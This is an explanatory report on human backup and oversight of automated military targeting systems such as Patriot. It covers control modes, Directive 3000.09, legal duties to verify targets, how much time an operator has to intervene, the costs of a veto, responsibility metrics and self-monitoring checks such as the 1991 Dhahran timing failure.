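# Human backup and oversight when automated targeting systems fail

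## How an automated engagement runs and where a person can step in

An automated targeting system uses software to detect, identify, rank or engage targets, with or without a person approving each step. Armed forces have used such systems for more than forty years, mainly against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for people to engage manually. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for the close defence of ships, entered service in 1980 and can search, track, fire and check the result with no operator input. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, followed in 1984. Most of these weapons have been used where there are few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the law of targeting, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend this automation to more kinds of targets and places.

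The most serious error such a system can make is to fire at something nobody wanted to hit, such as a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls this an "unintended engagement". In two such engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

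Several people can help prevent such an outcome. Operators at the battery watch the screen, and a tactical director at battalion level oversees several batteries. A controlling authority above them, which for Patriot belongs to the Air Force, can withhold permission to fire. Aircrew share this responsibility, because a pilot who keeps the identification equipment working and stays in the assigned corridor is easier to recognise. Any change from automated to human control of an engagement is a takeover, even if it is only a single veto or a ceasefire order.

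### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it and judging the result. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes a Patriot engagement as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks where people contribute. Dividing this cycle further, into eight steps, makes it easier to see where a person can intervene.

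To detect a target, the battery's radar sends out pulses, and software sorts the returning echoes from clutter and interference. The crew sees nothing until the software accepts an echo as an object, so there is little to veto yet. But they can change the sector the radar searches or warn other units that interference is likely.

The software then joins successive detections into a track, the running record of one object's position, speed, identity and number, which appears on the screen as a moving symbol. An operator can look at how the track has behaved since it appeared, and can ask a neighbouring unit whether it sees the same object. This comparison is routine over a data link, a network such as NATO's Link 16 through which ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks and their own positions. A friendly jet on the link reports its position, and the battery's screen can use that report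 to show the jet as a friend. This works only if the jet and the battery are both connected and the software matches the reported position to the right radar track.

Next, the software classifies the track by comparing its speed, altitude and flight path with stored profiles. It labels the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which is a weapon that homes in on radars. The operator sees the label and can query the system for the data behind it. An operator who doubts the label can change it or hold back the engagement while checking.

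Identification establishes whose aircraft it is. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may have failed or hold the wrong code, the battery's own equipment may be faulty, and civil airliners do not carry the secret military codes. People can contribute most at this step because they may know things the radar cannot measure, such as a flight plan, a radio call, or that friendly strike aircraft are due back at that hour. They also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may fire.

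The control mode, discussed below, determines whether a person or the software decides to fire. The launcher fires within moments of that decision. A crew that wants a margin of safety can keep its launchers on standby, so that the software cannot launch anything until a person readies them.

While the missile is in the air, an operator can still abort it, normally by commanding it to destroy itself. In US air defence, the order "cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also stops those missiles where the equipment allows it. A crew that orders "cease fire" when it means "hold fire" may wrongly believe it has saved an aircraft. Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor turns on its own seeker near the expected meeting point, so it may hit an object other than the one that produced the track on the screen.

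Finally, the system checks whether the target is still flying and may prepare another shot. The person's job is then to stop a second missile if the first engagement looks wrong, and to warn other batteries that may be relying on the same false information.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The equipment and the screen may be identical in both modes, but the result of doing nothing differs. An operator who is confused, distracted or too late lets a real attacker through in semi-automatic mode and fails to stop a mistaken shot in automatic mode.

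A battery can also run in automatic mode against ballistic missiles alone. A wrong label is then more dangerous, because any object that the software mistakes for a ballistic missile is handled in automatic mode instead of the more cautious mode used for other targets.

Hawley is not enthusiastic about Patriot's automatic mode, but he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to authorise each step. He describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator can steer an engagement without switching the automation off. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where almost anything incoming was a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are also friendly jets and ambiguous tracks. Hawley calls the logic brittle,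 meaning that it copes badly with unusual or unclear situations, which are the ones where a human backup matters.

In automatic mode, the operator's job is supervisory control, which means watching an automated process and stepping in when needed. Hawley thinks this is harder than manual work, because the operator must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens and must understand the air picture well enough to know when the machine is wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. His account is personal and covers only Patriot, but the problem is not unique to that weapon. Automation bias, the habit of following an automated system's output or lack of output despite evidence against it, makes the problem worse.

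### Systems that only propose targets

Decision-support systems work at a different pace. They generate assessments and recommendations, and people then decide whether to attack. The US Maven Smart System is the best-known example. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news report, describes commercial AI models helping US troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran.

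Such software feeds a longer process. In NATO's joint targeting cycle, as Sari describes it, repeated checks narrow a pool of candidate targets until commanders approve some of them. Deliberate targeting plans attacks in six phases on targets already known to exist. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late to be included. People therefore have minutes or days to reject a proposal or send it back for better intelligence, while a missile-defence crew may have seconds. But more time does not guarantee more scrutiny. A wrong entry can sit in a database for months and pass through several people, each of whom assumes that someone earlier checked it.

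The rules that apply to this software depend on whether it counts as a weapon. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems, which inform a decision, from autonomous weapons, which apply force. Directive 3000.09 likewise excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande reject that boundary in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without further human intervention, because the lethal choice is made in the software rather than the munition. Their argument is strong for software that can trigger a strike, but weaker for a tool whose output a person must still read and approve.

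### Six ways to fail

The Department of Defense directive defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include jamming, decoys, coding errors, human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". If a weapon system doesn't function as intended because its crew misread the console, that therefore counts as a failure of the system, and its designers have to account for it.

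| Type of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken equipment | A part stops working and the console shows it | A launcher drops out and its status display reports a fault |
| Silent failure | A fault leaves the display looking normal | Radar interference gave a Patriot crew a ballistic missile track with no missile behind it (Hawley) |
| Wrong classification | The object is real but its label is wrong | Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (Hawley) |
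| Stale data | Information that was once right has gone out of date | US forces hit an Iranian girls' school that reportedly outdated data listed as a military facility (NOTUS) |
| Lost communications | The link between the weapon and its operator fails | A drone cut off by jamming falls from the sky or drifts off course (CSIS) |
| Misunderstood mode | The crew thinks the system is in a different state | A director readied launchers as a preparation, and a battery in automatic mode fired (Hawley) |

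A human backup is best placed to handle broken equipment, because the operator can see the fault. Silent failures and stale data give no warning, so an operator can catch them only with evidence from outside the system. A misunderstood mode is worse, because the person who should prevent the shot triggers it. Real accidents combine these types of failure. For example, the false missile track and the misunderstood order in the table were both part of the loss of the F-18.

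### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued the current public text of the directive on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but several of its provisions directly concern human backup.

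The weapon must complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and make clear which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. These requirements address the visible kinds of failure in the table, because a status display can report only faults that the system has detected.

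The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement and periodically review that training. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers check that someone will monitor it for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures.

The directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure but has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. Under the general provision, a weapon that has strayed outside its limits and cannot reach anyone for input must end the engagement. A weapon that loses its link while still inside those limits may carry on, if its designers and reviewers have accepted that.

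The directive's categories resemble the two control modes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, and is "operator-supervised" if people can intervene and stop engagements. A battery with orders to shoot at any ballistic missile is acting autonomously, because picking a class of target does not count as selecting a specific group.

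Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they select and engage only "materiel" targets, such as incoming missiles, to defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption covers much of air defence, but the same design and training standards still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

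None of this requires a person to approve every shot. The directive's 2023 text allows for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the phrase does not appear in that text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same misreading of the 2012 version.

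The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version seems to be the latest public one. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

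The order worried some in Congress, including Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, he warned of the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset them if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. According to his office, one of the letter's six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the update is a chance to tighten definitions without a wholesale overhaul, because officials and critics routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

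### When someone must verify the target

The directive does not address when a target must be verified, a question that arises under international law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who chooses a specific target can do this before launch, but one who activates a weapon to find any target in a category does not yet know what it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) nevertheless suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch.

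Sari argues that nobody can fully discharge the duty to verify a target at the moment of activation. He divides the duty into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the object in law, and individuation, which means settling on the particular person or thing to attack. Because the duty attaches to the actual object of the attack, it stays open until someone or something has identified that object. Nor can anyone fully judge at activation that civilian harm will not be disproportionate, since that judgement presupposes a verified military target.

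The argument creates a difficulty for another ICRC position, that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If part of the verification happens after activation, either a person must still be able to do it or the machine does some of it. A crew using automatic mode sets it before the track exists, so the only human check on that track is the one they make while it is on the screen.

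International forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts is discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Its chair's draft, the "rolling text" of 5 June 2026, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and integrated technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. This working description binds no state. Sari objects to the drafting because neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic, since people write the target profile that the machine applies. He wants the negotiators to specify what the operator does and what the system does, instead of arguing over how to join the verbs in the definition.

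### A binding duty or "appropriate" judgement

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised US directive still allowed waivers of senior review and left key terms ambiguous. With Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it called for national law and a new treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He now argues that machines should flag contradictions but never make the lethal decision in close combat, where intent and context matter most. His own experience counts against that view, since a person made the decision with good information by the standards of the day. Ramos also concedes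 that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", but Hawley's description of the crowded lower sky where Patriot operates gives some reason to doubt this.

Supporters of the "appropriate" judgement standard argue that no single degree of control suits every weapon. A rule that a person must authorise each shot would leave a battery unable to defend against a ballistic missile attack. Bondar and Mande add that caution has a drawback, because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each use. Not all supporters of the flexible standard oppose legislation. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology, and that Congress could usefully enshrine the central place of humans in decisions to use force.

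Hawley's experience suggests that the choice between the two words matters less than it seems. For about twenty years, American air-defence systems operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Nobody defined it clearly, and officials treated it as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. Officials could treat a binding duty as met in the same way if its terms were equally vague.

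A draft US Senate defence bill is more concrete. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Armed Services Committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added a list of requirements. Systems would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. An inspector could test most of these requirements at a console, but could not test for "appropriate" judgment without such a list.

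The list, at least as the association reports it, gives no figure for time, and neither does the directive. The directive comes closest in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify how many seconds that takes.

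## How much time a person has and what a veto can save

The time a person has to take over is roughly the time from detection to the last useful moment to fire, minus the machine's processing time. A takeover can work only if this is longer than the person needs to notice a track, understand it, decide and act.

### A missile over the horizon

If a ship's radar stands 16 metres above the water and a missile flies 4 metres above the waves, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 24.7 km away. The radar's horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres, which here gives 4.12 × (4 + 2). At 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 88 seconds after it comes into view.

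The crew cannot use all 88 seconds. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 2.8 km away to avoid the wreckage, and its interceptor averages 700 metres per second. The interceptor takes 4 seconds to travel that far, and the missile would take another 10 seconds to reach the ship from there, so the ship must fire at least 14 seconds before impact. If the software takes 10 seconds to confirm the detection, form a track and classify it, a person has 64 seconds left.

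Suppose also that the operator takes 5 seconds to notice the track, 15 to understand it, 8 to decide and 2 to act. At 30 seconds per track, the operator can examine two missiles in turn but not a third. If eight arrive together, the operator has 8 seconds for each. The horizon is fixed, but the speeds, the safe distance and all the human and machine times are assumptions. An ambiguous track could take much longer to understand.

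The results are very different for other threats. The table uses the same 10 seconds of processing time for every threat. For the ballistic missile, it also assumes an interception 15 km away by an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second.

| Threat | Detected at | Speed | Time to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 24.7 km | 280 m/s | 88 s | 64 s |
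| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 24.7 km | 840 m/s | 29 s | 12 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 80 km | 1,500 m/s | 53 s | 18 s |
| Slow drone, seen at the horizon | 24.7 km | 50 m/s | 8 min | 7 min |
| Slow drone, seen late | 5 km | 50 m/s | 100 s | 30 s |

An operator who needs 30 seconds has too little time against the ballistic missile. The drone is slow enough for the operator to phone another unit, unless it is so small that the radar detects it only at 5 km, in which case the operator has less time than against the subsonic missile.

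A crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If it takes 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, the time a person has against the subsonic missile falls from 64 seconds to about 51. Against the supersonic missile, the crew would have to fire the first interceptor about 2 seconds after detection, before the software has finished processing.

In automatic mode the operator may have even less time, because the system can fire before the last useful moment. If it fires at the subsonic missile as soon as processing ends, the interceptor flies for about 22 seconds before reaching it, and during that time only an order to abort in flight can prevent a mistake. Designers could build in a delay before launch, but a long delay would leave no time for the second shot.

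Earlier detection helps more than hurrying the operator. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 3.6 seconds against the subsonic missile and 1.2 seconds against the supersonic one. An aircraft that sees over the ship's horizon can add many kilometres of warning through a data link. Warnings of automation failure also need to come early enough. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists 361 requirements collected from standards and research. One, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, is that early warnings of an automation failure should use estimates of how long the user needs to adjust.

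### What a veto saves and what it costs

A veto may not be worthwhile even when the operator has enough time to use it. If the machine would engage 1,000 tracks, 10 of them friendly and 990 hostile, an operator who stops 70% of the friendly engagements saves 7 aircraft. If the same operator also wrongly stops 5% of the hostile engagements, about 50 attackers get through. These inputs are all assumptions, and later sections cover how often people actually err. But when hostile tracks outnumber friendly ones by 99 to 1, even a low rate of wrong vetoes lets many attackers through.

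On these figures, the veto does more good than harm only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least seven times as bad as letting an attacker through. That is plausible when the attackers are cheap drones and there is another layer of defence behind the first, but much less so when each attacker is a missile heading for a crowded ship.

The operator gains most by avoiding wrong vetoes. Saving 90% of friendly aircraft instead of 70% rescues two more, while cutting wrong vetoes from 5% to 1% stops about 40 more attackers. An operator might therefore veto only on positive evidence, such as a radio call from the pilot, and not on a feeling of doubt. A software monitor that prompts the operator to intervene could make things worse if its false alarms lead to more wrong vetoes.

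The mix of tracks matters just as much. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18%. With that mix, the same operator would save about 127 friendly aircraft per 1,000 engagements and let through about 41 attackers. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate, but they show that friendly aircraft are not always rare.

The operator may be unable to tell friend from foe if the fault that misled the machine also corrupts the screen. Suppose this happens in 8 of the 10 friendly cases. The operator then has only a 5% chance of stopping each of those 8 engagements, the same as for a real attacker. The expected number of friendlies saved drops from 7 to about 1.8, while about 50 attackers still get through. A friendly loss would now have to be about 27 times as bad as a missed attacker for the veto to do more good than harm. If the screen is wrong in all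 10 cases, vetoing is no better than cancelling engagements at random.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that effective oversight requires judgement at least partly independent of the system. It draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose approval the process needs and one who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, only the second person provides oversight, and someone who routinely approves every output provides none. In a statement at the United Nations, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the United States delegation similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement.

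But the safety of either control mode also depends on what the operator checks. An operator in semi-automatic mode who checks the track against a flight plan has an independent basis for refusing, while one in automatic mode who looks only at the system's label does not.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily improve the result either. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. In that review, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The finding covers decision systems in general, so it gives no failure rate for a missile battery, but it is a reason not to assume that a veto can only help.

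### Measuring how much the human determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure a person's influence. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's output is known. For a weapon that classifies each object as a target or not, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (engage or do not engage), and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome when Y is known. The score is 0 if the machine's classification fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

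Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator reverses 10% of the target labels and 10% of the non-target labels. Before anyone knows the label, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the human share is about 47%. If the operator reverses only 1% of the labels in each group, the share falls to about 8%.

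The score measures influence, not usefulness, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer avoid this in their weapon example by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and weighs its output accordingly. They also assume that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar signature.

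Under those assumptions, the human share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. This sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. The human share drops below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how serious errors are. For example, an operator who cares far more than the designers about sparing civilians will sensibly override even a much more sensitive machine.

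Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model supports this warning but leaves out time. Because they assume that the operator manages to act, an operator who must authorise a shot can get the same score as one who must stop it. If the operator has 12 seconds for a job that takes 30 and does not act in time, a shot that needs authorisation is not fired, but a shot that needs a veto to stop it is.

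A dairy in Israel shows how the human share of responsibility can fall to zero. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alert that tells the dairy's control room that a milk container is empty and needs flushing. The alert is false about once a month across 30 containers, while each container produces 4.8 true alerts a day. Operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time without the alert. Even when an operator thinks the container still holds milk, the alert is 99.775% likely to be right. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary check costs 750. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which leaves the operator with no causal responsibility. When the researchers described a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined the milk, the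 shift supervisor still held the operator fully responsible.

The dairy operator should check a suspected false alert if a mistaken flush would cost more than about 440 times as much as an unnecessary check. Shooting down an airliner could easily be that much worse than briefly delaying a shot at a drone, though not necessarily worse than losing a ship. Even a very reliable machine may therefore justify a veto when a mistaken action would do far more harm than a delay and there is time to check.

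People do not always follow the best policy. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort rectangles by length with the help of a classifier. When the task was hard for the students and the classifier was accurate, the ideal human share under the model was 12%, but the students' actual share was 46%. The students and classifier together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so the students would have done better by following it. The result shows how a larger human role can make decisions worse, although the students faced none of the pressures of combat.

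The original model averages over many possible events, so it cannot show how much an operator contributed to one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds three retrospective measures. One estimates the average human's unique contribution to the outcomes of past events, and the other two concern a single interaction. Applying them to real systems means assuming that the systems' statistical behaviour is stable, which is doubtful in a war where both sides keep changing tactics.

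### When nobody answers

Designers must also decide whether the system fires, holds fire or hands the decision to another unit if the operator does not respond in time. Suppose the operator misses the deadline on 200 of the 1,000 tracks, with the same mix as the rest. Firing by default would engage 2 friendly aircraft, while holding fire would let 198 attackers through. Near a civil air corridor, where most tracks might be airliners, holding fire would be a much better default by the same calculation.

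An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive required a form of holding. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This prevented new mistakes after the link failed, but not mistakes in the targets already chosen.

Handing the track to a second operator may not be safer than either alternative, because it uses up time. If the first operator has not answered after 30 seconds and passing the track takes 5, the second has 29 seconds left against the subsonic missile, one second less than needed under the earlier assumptions. The second unit also needs its own view of the object, because a copy of the same false track provides no new information.

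Moving authority permanently to a higher level has a similar drawback. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force allowed batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short to get that authorisation, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much damage the rule would have allowed.

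Standards for robots typically require a safe state when a handover fails. According to Mavridou and colleagues, the robot must alert the operator and stay safe in the meantime. A factory robot can usually stop moving, but a ship under missile attack has no equally safe state, since holding fire may kill its crew. What the system does when the operator doesn't respond therefore has to depend on the threat. For example, it could fire at fast tracks heading for the ship and hold fire on everything else. This reduces the harm from a missing response but makes it more important that the machine classifies tracks correctly.

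### The case for letting the machine act

The case for automation is strongest in a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one. If 20 subsonic missiles arrive together, an operator has about 3 seconds for each. Even if a careful operator managed to judge all 20, a 5% chance of wrongly stopping each engagement would mean a 64% chance of letting at least one missile through, and one may be enough to sink the ship. Requiring individual approval would also give the enemy an easy way to win, by sending more missiles than the operator has time to approve shots against.

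Hawley is otherwise wary of automation but accepts this argument. He warns that operators can be overwhelmed if they authorise each shot, or if they supervise a system they distrust too much to let it work. The directive exempts operator-supervised defence against such attacks from senior review for similar reasons.

But the argument justifies automatic mode only during such an attack. By Hawley's account, each of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns began with a single misread track. Friendly fighters may also be flying among the attackers, and interference can create false tracks that look like a raid. If the software switches itself to automatic mode whenever it counts enough incoming missiles, a fault that creates false tracks can also trigger the switch, which removes the human check on those tracks.

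A better response to saturation is to make the human decision earlier. Commanders often have some warning of a raid, and can use it to clear friendly aircraft from a sector, limit automatic fire to certain speeds and directions, and set a time for automatic fire to end. One such decision covers every missile in the raid, so it takes no longer for a large raid than for a small one. But this approach depends on intelligence and on friendly pilots staying out of the sector.

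During the raid, an operator can still order a ceasefire, which also takes one decision no matter how many tracks are on the screen. If the order is wrong, every remaining attacker gets through, so a crew has good reason to hesitate. Hesitating can also do harm. In the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024, five minutes passed without a ceasefire order.

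## How a targeting system can detect its own failure

An operator with time to intervene still has to know that something is wrong, and the display often doesn't show it. Designers therefore add monitors, circuits or programs that check whether the system is working and warn the crew if it is not. Every monitor compares something the system produces with an expected result, so it misses any fault that doesn't make the two differ.

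### Equipment tests and the age of data

The simplest monitor is the built-in test. At start-up and at intervals afterwards, the equipment feeds itself a known signal, checks its own voltages and memory, and reports any part that fails. This catches a dead transmitter or a failed circuit board. It can miss faults outside what it measures, and it can miss working equipment with the wrong settings, such as a transponder still set to yesterday's code. An IFF fault went unnoticed aboard the USS Gettysburg in 2024.

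Built-in tests can also report faults that do not exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* reports that Pentagon testers recorded a significant number of these false alarms on EPAWSS, the F-15's electronic warfare system, although the problem has lessened since development testing ended. The magazine had earlier reported that frequent hardware failures might leave pilots distrusting the system or unaware that it had failed.

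A freshness check reads the observation time in each message and marks or drops data that is too old. A jet flying at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 km in ten seconds, so the limit for aircraft has to be a few seconds. For a building it may be months. The check fails if someone copies an old entry into a new target list and the software reads the list's date instead of the date when somebody last observed the target. The check also depends on the system's own clock being right.

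### Checking a track against its own prediction

Tracking software predicts where an object will be at the next radar measurement. A consistency check compares the prediction with the measurement:

d² = (prediction error)² / expected variance

The expected variance combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise in the measurement. In two dimensions, with independent errors and the same standard deviation σ in each direction, this becomes:

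d² = (eₓ² + eᵧ²) / σ²

If the software's model of motion and noise is right, d² (the squared error divided by the variance) exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time, so the check flags any value above 9.21. With a standard deviation of 20 m, the variance is 400 m². An error of 60 m gives 3,600 / 400 = 9, which passes. An error of 80 m gives 6,400 / 400 = 16, which the check flags. Chance alone would produce an error that large about once in 3,000 updates.

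With a 1% threshold, a system that updates 50 tracks every second would raise a false flag every two seconds on average. Designers can require several flags on one track before the system warns anyone, but this delays the warning.

The check catches sudden errors well, such as a track that jumps from one aircraft to another. It cannot catch a wrong identity, because an airliner with a hostile label still flies smoothly. It can also miss a slow drift. If a fault shifts each measurement 5 m further than the last, the software treats the shift as real motion and moves the track with it. The fault adds at most about 5 m to each prediction error, which raises the chance of a flag from 1% to about 1.1%. After 100 updates the track is 500 m from the aircraft. Only an outside reference, such as a second radar or a landmark at a known position, would reveal the error.

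On 25 February 1991, a timing error kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a small loss of precision each time the battery's computer converted its clock reading into a form it could calculate with. The error grew the longer the computer ran. The computer used the converted time to set the range gate, the area in which the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside that area.

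| Hours running | Time error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The target fell outside the range gate after about 20 hours of running time, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The range gate is a kind of consistency check, but here it made things worse because the software discarded a real missile that didn't match a faulty prediction. No part had broken, so a test for broken parts would have found nothing, and an error of a third of a second is too small for most freshness checks to catch. A counter that warned the crew after eight hours would have been enough, because restarting the system reset the clock.

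### Inputs unlike the training data

A machine-learned classifier normally has to choose from a fixed list of classes, so it assigns an unfamiliar object to one of them. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch this by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data. Familiar objects can also produce out-of-distribution inputs, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists sensor faults, unexpected weather and biased sampling among the causes.

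The problem is severe in radar images of the ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on ATRNet-STAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network identified 96.8% of vehicles in the kinds of scene it had trained on, but only 22.8% in new ones.

In another test, the training images showed 30 of the types from two angles, 15° and 60° above the horizontal, and the other ten types only from 15°. When the network had to identify those ten from 60°, it was right 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the other 30 types. It identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time at that angle, so a user might have thought it competent. As a simple monitor, Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image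 to an analyst if the gap is large. The system already has the information needed for this check, but the check would not catch a change of scene.

More general detectors give mixed results. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), US Navy and Air Force researchers Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested one on classifiers they had trained on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with added noise. The detector measured the distance from each new image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, and flagged the new image if that distance was greater than for 99% of the images in a reference set.

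The method flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise, but its flags were much less informative on radar images. With one classifier, it flagged 66% of the simulated images without added noise, yet the classifier was right about 98% of those it flagged. On real radar images it flagged 30%, and the classifier was right about 52% of the flagged images and 76% of the rest. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot replace a measure of accuracy. The flags on real images were somewhat informative, since all four classifiers they examined closely did worse on flagged images. But an operator who rejected every flagged image would have discarded more correct identifications than wrong ones.

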